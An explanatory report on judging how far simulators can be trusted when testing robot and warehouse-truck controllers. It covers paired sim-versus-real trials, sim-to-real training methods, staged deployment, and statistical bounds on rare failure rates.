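In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did count violations in paired trials of a robot arm doing household tasks. They tested three controllers, $\pi_{0.5}$, $\pi_0$ and GR00T N1.6, all neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In the clutter task, the arm had to take an object from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the drawer task, it had to open a drawer without harming an object in the drawer's path.

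Each controller attempted both tasks in the usual scene and in changed scenes, where the target object looked different or the objects were in different positions. Peng and colleagues ran 30 trials in the simulator and 30 on the real arm for each of the twelve combinations of controller, task and scene type.

Across the twelve cells, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success (completing the task without a violation), but only 0.09 for violations. In total, the controllers succeeded in 131 of 360 simulated runs and 134 of 360 real ones, but they committed violations in 46 simulated runs and 123 real ones.

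| Runs with a violation, out of 30 (simulated / real) | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$ | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, usual scene | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed scenes | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Drawer, usual scene | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Drawer, changed scenes | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

Half of the simulated cells had no violations, which could lower the correlation without any fault in the simulator. If violations were rare in both the simulator and the real warehouse, 30 runs per cell would be too few to tell the cells apart. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/30}$, or about 5.5 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a real pattern.

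That explanation doesn't hold for the clutter task. The same six cells had 57 violations in 180 real runs, and 53 of those were in the 90 runs with changed scenes, a rate of 59%. A simulator with that violation rate would almost never produce 90 runs without a violation. The simulator therefore missed failures that were common on the real arm.

Leaving out the clutter cells doesn't help either, since the correlation across the six drawer cells is 0.02. In the usual drawer scene, GR00T N1.6 had the most violations both in simulation and in reality. In the changed scenes, the simulated ranking was the exact reverse of the real one. A buyer who chose the controller with the lowest simulated rate there would have picked $\pi_{0.5}$, which committed violations in 19 of 30 real runs. GR00T N1.6 had the fewest real violations in those scenes, but 25 of its 30 runs ended with neither a violation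 nor a success, so it may have done very little.

The correlation of 0.09 is uncertain. If the twelve cells were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.6, but they are not fully independent because they come from only two physical setups. A moderate correlation is therefore possible. The much lower number of simulated violations is stronger evidence of a problem than the correlation.

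The simulator's physics may not be the only cause. Peng and colleagues matched the scenes only approximately, and they didn't judge the simulated and real runs in the same way. A program checked the simulated runs against fixed rules, such as whether an object in the clutter task had tilted by more than 45 degrees, while an operator judged the real runs. In the larger benchmark, the program found no violations in 5,775 simulated clutter runs, although in many of them the arm never touched an object. The simulated tableware may be too stable, or the rules may miss events that a person would count as violations. Having the operator judge recordings of simulated runs would help to tell these explanations apart.

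GR00T N1.6 knocked over the object before opening the drawer both in the simulator and on the real arm. The simulator was therefore useful for showing that this failure can happen, even though its violation rates were unreliable.

### What this means for a warehouse

The design of the ManiGuard trials, which uses several controllers, matched scenes, changed conditions and a separate count of violations, applies directly to warehouse simulators. The warning against treating success as evidence of safety also applies, because a simulator can predict delivery times accurately and still get collision rates wrong. Testing under changed conditions is especially important because a warehouse rarely keeps the layout and stock it had when the simulator was fitted.

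A warehouse simulator could agree with reality better or worse than ManiGuard's, so the numbers don't transfer. Many of the arm's violations involve grasping and pushing small objects, which are hard to simulate, while a truck on a flat floor touches little besides the floor. But the arm worked alone, and a warehouse adds traffic and people.

Violations are also much rarer in a warehouse. The real arm committed one in about a third of its runs. If a fleet has one collision per 10,000 operating hours, 360 real runs of five minutes each would contain 0.003 collisions on average, and no paired trial of that size could measure the rate. The tester can compare more frequent events instead, such as scanner stops, hard braking and the smallest gap between two trucks. If the simulated trucks trigger their scanners half as often as the real ones, the simulated collision rate deserves little trust.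 Good agreement on scanner stops is only indirect evidence about collisions, because a collision may need a brake failure that no trial included. (The calculation of real failure rates, later on, covers how to combine paired trials with many simulated runs.)

### What credibility frameworks ask for

Aerospace and road transport have formal rules for deciding when to trust a simulation. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, covers verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the equations describe the real system. It also covers the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results, how sensitive they are to changes, and the model's history of use. Decision-makers see a rating for each factor, so they can tell when a well-programmed simulation lacks real measurements.

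The United Nations guidelines for assessing automated vehicles cover similar questions under five headings: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended assessment. The last matches the idea of judging a simulator against a stated claim. A site owner could put the same questions to a supplier who advertises a "high-fidelity" digital twin, although neither document was written for warehouses.

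### Published checks of warehouse simulators

In warehouse research, "validation" often means comparing one model with another. *Modeling and Analysis of Multi-Line Orders* (2024) validates a set of queueing equations against a simulation, with 20 runs of 1,000 simulated hours for each scenario. Such a comparison can reveal mistakes in the equations, but it would miss a wrong assumption that both models share, such as how long a picker takes. In *Reconstruction and Discrete-Event Simulation Assessment of an Analytical Cycle-Time Model*, Moursi and Stohy (2026) simulated robotic picking in 174 scenarios and got results close to those from a set of formulas, but they state that this agreement does not validate the simulation against an operating warehouse.

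*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) makes the same distinction for a related system. In all 2,280 simulated runs, the completed and unfinished requests added up to the number created. The paper notes that these totals can match even if the assumptions about service are wrong, and that nobody had compared the model with observed delivery times.

Running the same control software in the simulator and the real warehouse reduces the differences between them. *From Simulation to Real-World Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (2018) describes a four-step transition that begins by turning a warehouse simulator into the core software of a real system. A test bench then connects this software to a mobile industrial robot. Reusing the software removes errors that come from rewriting the controller, but it doesn't make the simulated wheels or workers more realistic.

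*Multi-Agent Path Finding with Real Robot Dynamics and Interdependent Tasks* (2024) uses site data and describes its simulated travel times as highly accurate compared with measurements in the real warehouse. But travel times are a weak test of braking. The paper's simulated robots drive at up to 0.2 m/s, and loaded ones accelerate and brake at 0.25 m/s², so a straight 10-metre trip takes 50.8 seconds. If real acceleration and braking were 20% weaker, the trip would take only 0.2 seconds longer, but the stopping distance would grow from 8 to 10 cm.

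Tang and colleagues went further and ran their learned scheduling controller in a production warehouse, where they report consistent improvements on all key measures. This suggests that a controller developed in simulation can be useful on real robots, but it doesn't show how closely the simulated results matched the real ones. It is also weak evidence about collisions, because the controller chooses which shelves to move and where to take them but doesn't steer or brake the robots.

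To check whether a simulator ranks scheduling methods correctly, a site would have to run at least two methods in the simulator and on real robots. It could alternate the methods from day to day on the real robots so that each method faces similar orders.

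## Training in the simulator and moving to real robots

A simulator that fails some of these checks may still be good enough for training. Suppose its trucks brake harder than real ones, so the controller learns to follow other trucks too closely. If the engineers then test the controller in a second simulator with accurate brakes, the simulated trucks collide, and the engineers correct the first simulator and train again, losing only some computing time. If the second simulator has the same unrealistic brakes, the controller passes the test, and the engineers discover the error when real trucks collide.

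Training can therefore tolerate more error than testing, but only if the test does not share the error and the correction comes before any harm. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) uses a five-state example to show that the best controller in a simulator may take a shortcut through a state from which a real robot cannot recover.

### Learning actions in a simulator built in 20 minutes

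*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) used a crude simulator to prepare a two-armed robot on wheels for wiping a whiteboard and clearing rubbish off a table. Each simulated scene took under 20 minutes to build from ready-made models. The whiteboard scene had a board the robot could touch, but no pen marks to wipe and no reward for cleaning.

In the simulator, the robot learned a set of reusable actions, each of which mainly changed one thing, such as the position of the robot's base, the direction of its camera or its contact with the board. Penalties for collisions, excessive force, large movements and sudden changes discouraged dangerous actions. A second controller then learned on the real robot which action to choose. Each action lasted five seconds, so 50 minutes of real practice required 600 choices, compared with 30,000 if the controller had chosen every movement command.

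The researchers compared SLAC with three other methods on four tasks, with ten trials per task after training. These are the totals:

| Method | Successes in 40 trials | Safety violations during real practice |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| Controller trained in simulation and used unchanged | 8 | No real practice |
| Learning from scratch on the real robot | 0 | 45 |
| Real practice combined with simulated experience | 9 | 130 |

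The crude simulator was good enough for learning useful actions but not whole tasks, since controllers taken straight from simulation succeeded in only 8 of 40 trials. Simulated experience did not make real practice safe, because the method that combined simulated experience with real practice had the most violations. SLAC's penalties probably helped, but the published comparisons do not separate their effect from that of the reusable actions.

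SLAC still had one violation for every 40 minutes of practice. That rate may be acceptable for a single robot under supervision, but not for a fleet in a working warehouse. The set of actions also stays fixed during real practice, so the second controller cannot fix them if none works well on the real robot.

### When simpler physics gave better controllers

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that more detailed physics can make training worse. Their four-legged robots had to reach a goal up to 30 metres away using a depth camera and no map. The simple simulator moved the robot straight to where its commanded speed would take it in one second. The detailed one used a simulated leg controller to turn each command into joint forces, and calculated motion and contacts 240 times per second.

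The researchers then tested the controllers on a real Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each type of training. Controllers trained with simple physics reached the goal in every run. Those trained with detailed physics reached it in 40% of runs after training in one simulator and in about two thirds after training in another.

Speed explains much of the difference. In one comparison, the simple simulator produced 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven days. Controllers trained with detailed physics had also adapted to quirks of the program they were trained in. One type of controller succeeded in 49.8% of episodes in the program it was trained in, but in 22.3% in another program with detailed physics.

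Simple physics worked because Spot comes with a good walking controller, so the learned controller only had to choose speeds and directions. Truong and colleagues expect tasks such as delicate gripping to need accurate physics. Many warehouse trucks also have built-in motor controllers, so a learned controller that chooses only speeds and directions could work for them too, although a heavily loaded truck may follow speed commands less closely.

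The team also made the simple simulator more realistic in one way, with little extra work. They measured 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds and added similar random errors during training. Path efficiency, which reaches 100% if every run succeeds by the shortest route, rose from about 83% to 88–89%.

The simulators were less reliable for testing. Of the two types of controller trained with detailed physics, the first succeeded in 60% of runs on simulated copies of the lobby routes and the second in 20%. On the real robot, the first succeeded in 40% of runs and the second in about two thirds. Each had only 15 real runs, so the reversal could be due to chance, but a buyer who relied on the simulated results would probably have chosen the worse controller.

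Even the controllers with perfect success rates often came close to obstacles. The team left Spot's own collision avoidance on, with a threshold of 10 centimetres, and counted how often the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. The controllers trained with simple physics did so an average of 2.5 to 4.5 times per run, or about once every 7 to 11 seconds. Those trained with detailed physics averaged 12.9 and 41.2 times per run.

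### A limit met in simulation and broken on the real robot

A controller trained with a cost limit usually ends up close to it, because taking more risk often brings more reward. Even a small underestimate of the cost can then put the real robot over the limit.

In *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), ordinary controllers trained under varied simulated conditions met the cost limit in simulation but clearly broke it on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car incurred costs for hitting obstacles (more for harder impacts) and for leaving a marked area. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range. The evidence comes from five real trials per controller on the car and ten on the Go1.

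As and colleagues prove a bound that, in simplified form, is

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + G(\pi)$$

Here $C$ is the expected cost of controller $\pi$. The gap $G$ depends on how inaccurate the simulator's predictions are in the situations the controller visits, and on how much those errors can affect the cost. A controller can therefore reduce its gap by avoiding situations that the simulator predicts badly.

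The gap also exists between simulators. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) moved a drone controller from its training simulator to a more realistic one. Over 100 flights, the deepest intrusion into an obstacle's boundary on each flight averaged 18.8 millimetres, up from 0.1, and the worst was 97.1. The paper suggests making the obstacles correspondingly larger during training. A real drone flew ten of the 100 test cases without intruding, but a controller that intrudes on one flight in ten would still have a 35% chance of completing ten flights without doing so.

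### Varying the simulator during training

*Domain randomisation* means training in many versions of the simulator with different values for uncertain properties, such as friction, load and delay. A controller trained on both slippery and dry floors is less likely to depend on one exact friction value.

The method usually limits the average cost over all versions of the simulated floor. Suppose a controller's cost per shift is 2, 3, 4, 6 and 15 in five versions. The average of 6 meets a limit of 10, but if the real floor resembles the last version, the cost will be about 15. The tester should therefore check the cost in each version as well as the average.

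A wider range of values does not help if the simulator leaves out an important process. As and colleagues trained the race car's controller in a simulator without tyre forces and tested it in one that included them. They widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the controller still broke the limit.

### Tightening the limit by a margin

The engineers can also train with a stricter limit than the real one. Suppose a truck fleet incurs one cost point whenever two trucks pass within 50 centimetres of each other, and the site allows an average of 10 points per shift. Paired trials suggest that the real cost is 4 points higher than the simulated one, so the engineers train with a limit of 10 − 4 = 6. Suppose also that each additional point the controller may use allows 20 more deliveries. (All these numbers are invented.)

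| True gap | Real cost per shift | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The limit holds, but 3 unused points cost the site about 60 deliveries |
| 4 | 10 | The controller uses exactly what the site allows |
| 7 | 13 | The controller breaks the limit by 30%, although the simulated cost is still 6 |

Underestimating the gap between the simulator and the real robots leads the robots to exceed the safety limit, but overestimating it reduces deliveries. Suppose the limit is 10 and paired trials give a plausible range of 2 to 7 for the gap. A cautious engineer subtracts 7 and trains with a limit of 3. If the gap could be more than 10, no margin is large enough, and the engineers need a better simulator or a narrower claim.

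The gap between simulated and real cost can also change with the controller. Suppose the simulator misses 40% of close passes. A cautious existing controller with a simulated cost of 3 has a real cost of 5, so the engineers measure a gap of 2 and set the training limit at 8. If the new controller reaches that limit in simulation, its real cost is 8/0.6, or about 13, so the engineers should measure the gap with controllers that drive about as aggressively as the new one.

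As and colleagues tried tighter cost limits in simulation for the race car. The cost on the real car fell but remained too high, even with a simulated limit of zero, because the learning algorithm failed to find a controller that met that limit. A uniform margin also makes the controller equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

### Penalising actions on which simulators disagree

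SPiDR makes the controller more cautious where simulated predictions are uncertain. For each action, it asks several versions of the simulator for the next state and measures how much the answers vary. The training cost becomes

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a)$$

where $c$ is the ordinary cost, $v$ is the variance of the predicted next states, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

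The stopping-distance formula shows how such a penalty could affect a truck. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and possible decelerations of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 m/s², a truck travelling at 3 m/s needs 3.6, 2.85 or 2.4 metres to stop. At 1 m/s, it needs 0.53, 0.45 or 0.40 metres. The variance in stopping distance is 81 times greater at the higher speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and variance with the square of distance. Training with this penalty therefore strongly favours slowing down where the truck may have to brake.

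In As and colleagues' real trials, SPiDR kept both robots within their limits. The car performed its task better than with ordinary domain randomisation, which made it overshoot the target. The Go1 completed every trial without falling with SPiDR, but only about 12% with RAMU, another robust learning method, though RAMU trained with a single version of the simulator. In simulated tests, eight versions were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using up to 32 added little training time.

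The method guarantees safety only if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error. If every version of the simulator leaves out tyre forces, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty will then be too small.

Although As and colleagues call the transfer "zero-shot", meaning that the controller runs on the real robot without further training, their procedure for choosing $\lambda$ uses real trials. Engineers start with a large value and reduce it until the cost measured on the real robot approaches the limit. The first trial is safe only if their initial guess is large enough.

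Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also transferred controllers to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The drone flew between set points without collisions. Their method can limit the probability that a run contains any collision, instead of the average number of collisions. It also includes a margin, but this one covers errors in estimating cost from simulated runs, and part of it shrinks as the number of runs grows. If real brakes are weaker than simulated ones, more simulated runs will not correct the estimate. They acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

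### Replacing unsafe actions

*Shielding* adds a check between the controller and the motors. If the controller outputs an action that would break a rule, the shield replaces it with a permitted one. For example, a shield could calculate a truck's stopping distance several times per second and brake when the gap ahead becomes too short.

The shield's rule may also use wrong numbers. If it is based on how a truck brakes on a clean floor, it lets the truck drive too fast on a dusty one. The rule is still easier to check than a whole simulator, because it depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure on a real truck. They can then use the lowest deceleration they measured.

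A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. Braking is usually safe for a single truck, but in a fleet it can cause a collision with the truck behind or, like a scanner stop, a blockage. A shield cannot replace the independent protective layer, because it often relies on the same computer and position data as the controller.

Mestres and colleagues point out that shields do not make the controller learn to be safe. If the engineers train with the shield on and never penalise its interventions, the controller may learn to drive fast at every obstacle and rely on the shield to brake. Penalising each intervention removes this incentive. The tester should also log the interventions, because a rising number suggests that the controller is facing conditions it did not learn to handle.

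### Deployment in three steps

Even with these remedies, the first real run can bring surprises, so it should happen where they would do little harm. A site can introduce the controller in three steps, setting the conditions for ending each step before it starts. The protective layer stays on throughout. The thresholds below are examples.

| Step | What drives the trucks | What it can reveal | Stop if |
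|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | The old controller; the site only records the new one's commands | Missing data, slow computation, forbidden commands | A command breaks a fixed rule, or more than one in 100,000 arrives late |
| Closed zone at reduced speed | The new controller, with no people present | Braking errors, blockages, trouble between trucks | Trucks touch, or scanner stops are twice as frequent as in simulation |
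| Wider use | The new controller, on a growing share of the fleet | Problems at busy hours and around people | A truck touches a person, or the fleet incurs more than 100 cost points in ten shifts |

In the parallel run, the new controller receives live data, but its decisions never affect that data. If it would have moved a truck into a crossing five seconds earlier than the old controller did, the recording does not show how the other trucks would have responded.

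*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that gets more information from this step. It estimates the new controller's cost from records of the old controller, giving more weight to actions that the new one would choose more often. Suppose the old controller slows down at a crossing 80% of the time, at an average cost of 0.5, and keeps its speed 20% of the time, at an average cost of 2. Its expected cost is 0.8. If the new controller would keep its speed 60% of the time, records of trucks that kept their speed count three times as much and the others half as much. The new controller's expected cost is then 1.4.

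Dejavu approves the new controller only when a cautious upper estimate of its cost is below the limit. It also caps the total probability of ever approving an unsafe controller, however many candidates the site tests. If that cap is 5%, the simplest version allows a 2.5% chance of wrongful approval on the first test, 0.83% on the second, 0.42% on the third, and so on. Training in a poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it may produce candidates that need more real data to pass.

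The method would be hard to apply to many warehouses as they are. The records of an if-else controller contain nothing about alternative actions, so the site would have to let the controller vary its actions slightly, within safe bounds. The weights also multiply over successive decisions. A record of ten decisions with a weight of three each counts 59,049 times, so the site needs an enormous number of records unless the new controller stays close to the old one. The estimate applies only while the warehouse behaves as it did when the site collected the records.

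In the closed zone, the engineers can see what happens when the new controller drives. At 1 m/s, the truck from the earlier example stops in 0.45 metres, compared with 2.85 at 3 m/s, and has one ninth of the kinetic energy. But some problems are harder to notice at low speed. During a 0.2-second delay, the truck travels 20 centimetres at 1 m/s and 60 at 3 m/s, so the engineers should raise the speed in stages and repeat the trials at each one. Truong and colleagues' use of two distances suits this step because the scanner can stop the truck at one distance while the software counts near misses at a larger one.

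For wider use, the stopping condition has to allow for chance. A controller that causes eight independent close passes per shift on average will still exceed the limit of 10 in about 18% of shifts. A rule that ends the trial after one bad shift would soon reject this controller, but its chance of causing more than 100 close passes over ten shifts is only about 1%. For serious events, the site should stop after the first one, find the cause and return to the step that can test the correction.

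### When a change requires new tests

A change requires new tests if it takes the warehouse outside the conditions named in the claim or affects something the earlier tests depended on. The site does not have to repeat every earlier test.

A new wall can create a blind corner, and closing an aisle can send its traffic through another aisle. Both layout changes affect how often dangerous situations arise, so the site should rerun the traffic simulation and repeat closed-zone trials at any new blind corner. Earlier braking tests remain valid if the floor surface and slope are the same.

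Suppose a truck weighs 1,000 kg, including its maximum tested load of 500 kg, and the site wants to add another 150 kg. If brake strength limits deceleration, the extra weight reduces it from 2 to 1.74 m/s² and increases the stopping distance at 3 m/s from 2.85 to 3.19 metres. The truck can still stop within a 4-metre gap, but no longer within a 3-metre one. A taller load of the same weight may leave the braking distance unchanged but tip over or block a sensor, so it needs different tests.

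Increasing a fleet from 20 to 30 trucks raises the number of possible pairs from 190 to 435. If traffic spreads evenly over the same floor, trucks will meet about 2.3 times as often. Collision rates and blockage estimates from the smaller fleet no longer apply. Each truck's stopping distance stays the same, but commands may take longer to reach the trucks over a busier radio network.

A retrained controller also needs to repeat the parallel run and the closed-zone tests, even if nothing in the warehouse has changed. Testing should start with the situations where its commands differ most from the previous version's.

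## Calculating what simulated runs say about the real failure rate

Closed-zone trials can reveal that a controller brakes late, but no site can run enough of them to measure the rate of a collision that happens once in a million runs. The tester has to estimate rates that low from simulated runs. Running more simulations reduces the error from having too few runs, but not the error from differences between the simulator and the real warehouse.

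### What a clean record shows

Suppose a simulated fleet completes $n$ independent runs without a violation. If the violation rate in the simulator is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The probability of seeing no violations falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. Any rate above $3/n$ would therefore have produced at least one violation with at least 95% probability, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$.

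Supporting a claim of less than one violation in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a violation. If each run covers five minutes of traffic, that is 250,000 hours, or more than 28 years. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time can finish them in about ten days.

One violation raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the same claim needs 4.7 million runs. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who plans 3 million runs, sees one violation and extends the test to 4.7 million has only about 92% confidence, because the test had two chances to pass. If the engineers correct the controller after the violation, the count of runs restarts at zero.

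Random testing can miss rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stand, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the controller by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36.

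The runs also have to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that trials on real robots may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. When simulated runs are correlated, the usual cause is reused random numbers. If 3 million runs replay 1,000 sets of random numbers 3,000 times each, then $n$ is 1,000 and the limit is 0.3%.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises first asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them. RWARE's robots cannot collide, so 3 million runs without a collision would not show how often real robots collide.

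Even with a good collision log, $3/n$ is an upper bound only on the simulator's failure rate. Three billion runs without a collision would put that rate below one in a billion, but if the simulated brakes are too strong, the real rate could still be one in a thousand.

### How small errors add up over a run

After the same action in the same state, the probabilities of the next states may differ between the simulator and the real warehouse. The *total variation distance* measures this difference as the largest gap between the two probabilities of any set of next states. If a real truck skids in one step out of 1,000 and a simulated truck never does, but they otherwise behave identically, the distance is 0.001.

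Suppose the distance is at most $e$ at every step, whatever the state and action. Imagine the simulator and the real warehouse running side by side from the same starting state, with the same controller. We can match up their random outcomes so that both reach the same next state with a probability of at least $1-e$. As long as they agree, the controller receives the same data in both and chooses the same action, so the chance that they separate at the next step is again at most $e$. Over $H$ steps, these chances add up to at most $He$. If the two never separate, a violation happens in both or in neither. The probabilities of a violation therefore satisfy

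$$\left|P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{sim}}\right| \le He$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For the bound to be at most one in a million over 1,000 steps, $e$ must be at most one in a billion.

The limited number of runs adds further uncertainty. To claim a real failure rate below one in a million, the tester could allow half of that margin for each source of uncertainty, which requires 6 million simulated runs without a failure and an $e$ of half a billionth.

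Nobody could confirm such a small $e$ by measurement alone. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that even one kind of skid happens less than once in a billion steps takes 3 billion real steps without that skid. Those steps would make up 3 million real runs of 1,000 steps each, which would test the controller directly without a simulator.

The error in a controller's total reward or cost grows faster. If each step's cost is between 0 and 1, the expected cost at step $t$ can be wrong by up to $te$, and the total over the whole run by up to about $H^2e/2$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same quadratic growth. With $e = 0.001$, the total can be wrong by about 0.8 out of a possible 40 over 40 steps, and by about 500 out of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 steps. This is a good reason to keep practice runs inside a predictive model short, as Andersen and colleagues did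 with their horizon of 40.

### When a better bound is possible

Part of the problem is the addition. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that adding up errors in this way lets more than 100% of the probability go wrong. At least $(1-e)^H$ of the probability still agrees after $H$ steps, so the difference is at most

$$1-(1-e)^H$$

For $e = 0.001$ and $H = 1{,}000$, this bound gives 63% instead of 100%, which is still useless for a safety claim. When $He$ is small, the two bounds are almost the same.

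Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no better bound is possible from $e$ and $H$ alone. In warehouse terms, a real truck leaves its lane with probability $e$ at every step and never returns, while a simulated truck always stays in its lane. The probability that the real truck has left its lane after $H$ steps is exactly $1-(1-e)^H$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses this kind of result to argue for changing how simulators learn from data, since better analysis of the same error will not help.

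For most simulators the bound is still far too pessimistic, because it treats every error as if it could cause a violation. If a simulated truck always stops exactly 1 millimetre short of where the real one stops, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so $e$ is 1. The bound also applies the error from the worst state to every step, and it assumes that once the simulated and real runs differ, they never match again.

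A tester who knows more about the errors can do better in several ways:

- **Errors occur only in some places.** *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the bound that averages the error over the states the controller visits in the simulator. If the simulator is wrong by 0.001 at crossings and exact elsewhere, and a run includes ten steps at crossings, the bound falls from 1 to 0.01. The error has to come from the new controller's driving, not the old one's.
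- **Small errors have small effects.** *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) assumes that expected cost changes smoothly with quantities such as friction. The extra cost on the real robot is then at most a constant times the error in those quantities. But someone has to know the constant, and near a collision a small change in braking can have a large effect.
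- **Errors have a physical limit.** Suppose measurements show that a truck's deceleration never falls below 1.5 m/s² and its delay never exceeds 0.2 seconds. From 3 m/s it then needs at most 3.6 metres to stop, so it cannot hit a stationary truck 4 metres ahead, however many steps the run has.

The last assumption is the most useful for a safety claim, but it applies only to hazards simple enough for such a calculation. For other hazards, it is easier to measure how much whole simulated runs differ from real ones.

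### Combining many simulated runs with a few paired trials

Suppose violations occur in 4% of a very large number of simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, three violations occur in the simulator and six on the real floor. The real rate in the pairs is three percentage points higher than the simulated rate, and adding this difference to the 4% gives an estimated real rate of 7%.

In general, with $N$ simulated runs and $n$ paired trials, the estimate is

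$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

Here $\tilde{f}_j$ is the result of an additional simulated run, and $y_i$ and $f_i$ are the real and simulated results of pair $i$. Each result is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the simulator's average error is the same in both sums, the error cancels out. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply it to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

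The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. Suppose the real violation rate is 5%, and the tester has 100 paired trials and an unlimited number of simulated runs. Real trials alone give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/100}$, or 2.2 percentage points. If the simulator agrees with reality in 97% of trials, only 3% of the differences are nonzero, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.03/100}$, or 1.7 points. The tester would need 158 real trials to reach the same precision without a simulator.

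If the simulator also has violations in 5% of runs but they are unrelated to the real ones, the standard error rises to 3.1 points, though the estimate is still correct on average. To prevent this increase, *PPI++* (2023) proposes multiplying every simulated result by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the simulator and brings the standard error back to 2.2 points.

| Simulator | Trials in which it agrees with reality | Standard error with full weight | Standard error with the best weight |
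|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts most violations | 97% | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Never shows a violation | 95% | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Shows unrelated violations | 90.5% | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |

How often a simulator agrees with reality is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness. A simulator that never shows a violation agrees with reality in 95% of trials but provides no useful information.

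*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weight. With unlimited simulated runs, this weight reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance. If simulated and real violations in a warehouse had a correlation of only 0.09, as violation rates did in the trials by Peng and colleagues, the reduction would be less than 1%.

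In practice, the correlation between simulated and real results can be almost perfect or close to zero. Luo and colleagues reconstructed 138 real intersection scenes in a driving simulator and compared the simulated and real values of the closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation was 0.995, and real driving alone would have needed 807 scenes for equal precision. For a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, the correlation over 200 pairs of simulated and real runs was 0.07, and adding simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. The team then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was still only about 6% lower than with real trials alone, partly because the pairs used for training could not also be used for the estimate.

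### What the method saved on a real robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested two controllers that pick up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. One had learned to pick up only a tomato, and the other was $\pi_0$, trained further on seven objects. The test used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and each attempt was scored from 0 to 1 for how far the arm got through the task. Each estimate combined 60 paired trials with at least 700 more simulated ones.

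| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real-minus-simulated differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | More than 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | More than 20% |
| $\pi_0$, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Combining real and simulated trials at full weight helps only when the differences between their scores vary less than the real scores do. The third test saved nothing because the real arm scored 98% on average, so its scores varied little, and the simulator did not predict the few failures. A warehouse fleet that rarely has a violation is in a similar position.

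For the tomato controller, the saving should be nearly half, judging by the variances alone. The actual saving was smaller, probably because Badithela and colleagues used confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. These intervals must allow for the full range of possible values, which is −1 to 1 for differences but only 0 to 1 for scores. The usual shortcut of estimating the variance from the pairs gives narrower intervals, but in their tests these could miss the true average more often than they should.

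The team took two precautions that would also help in a warehouse. It used the same random seed for the controller in the real and simulated halves of each pair, and for each real starting position it averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions. These steps reduce random differences between the halves without more real trials.

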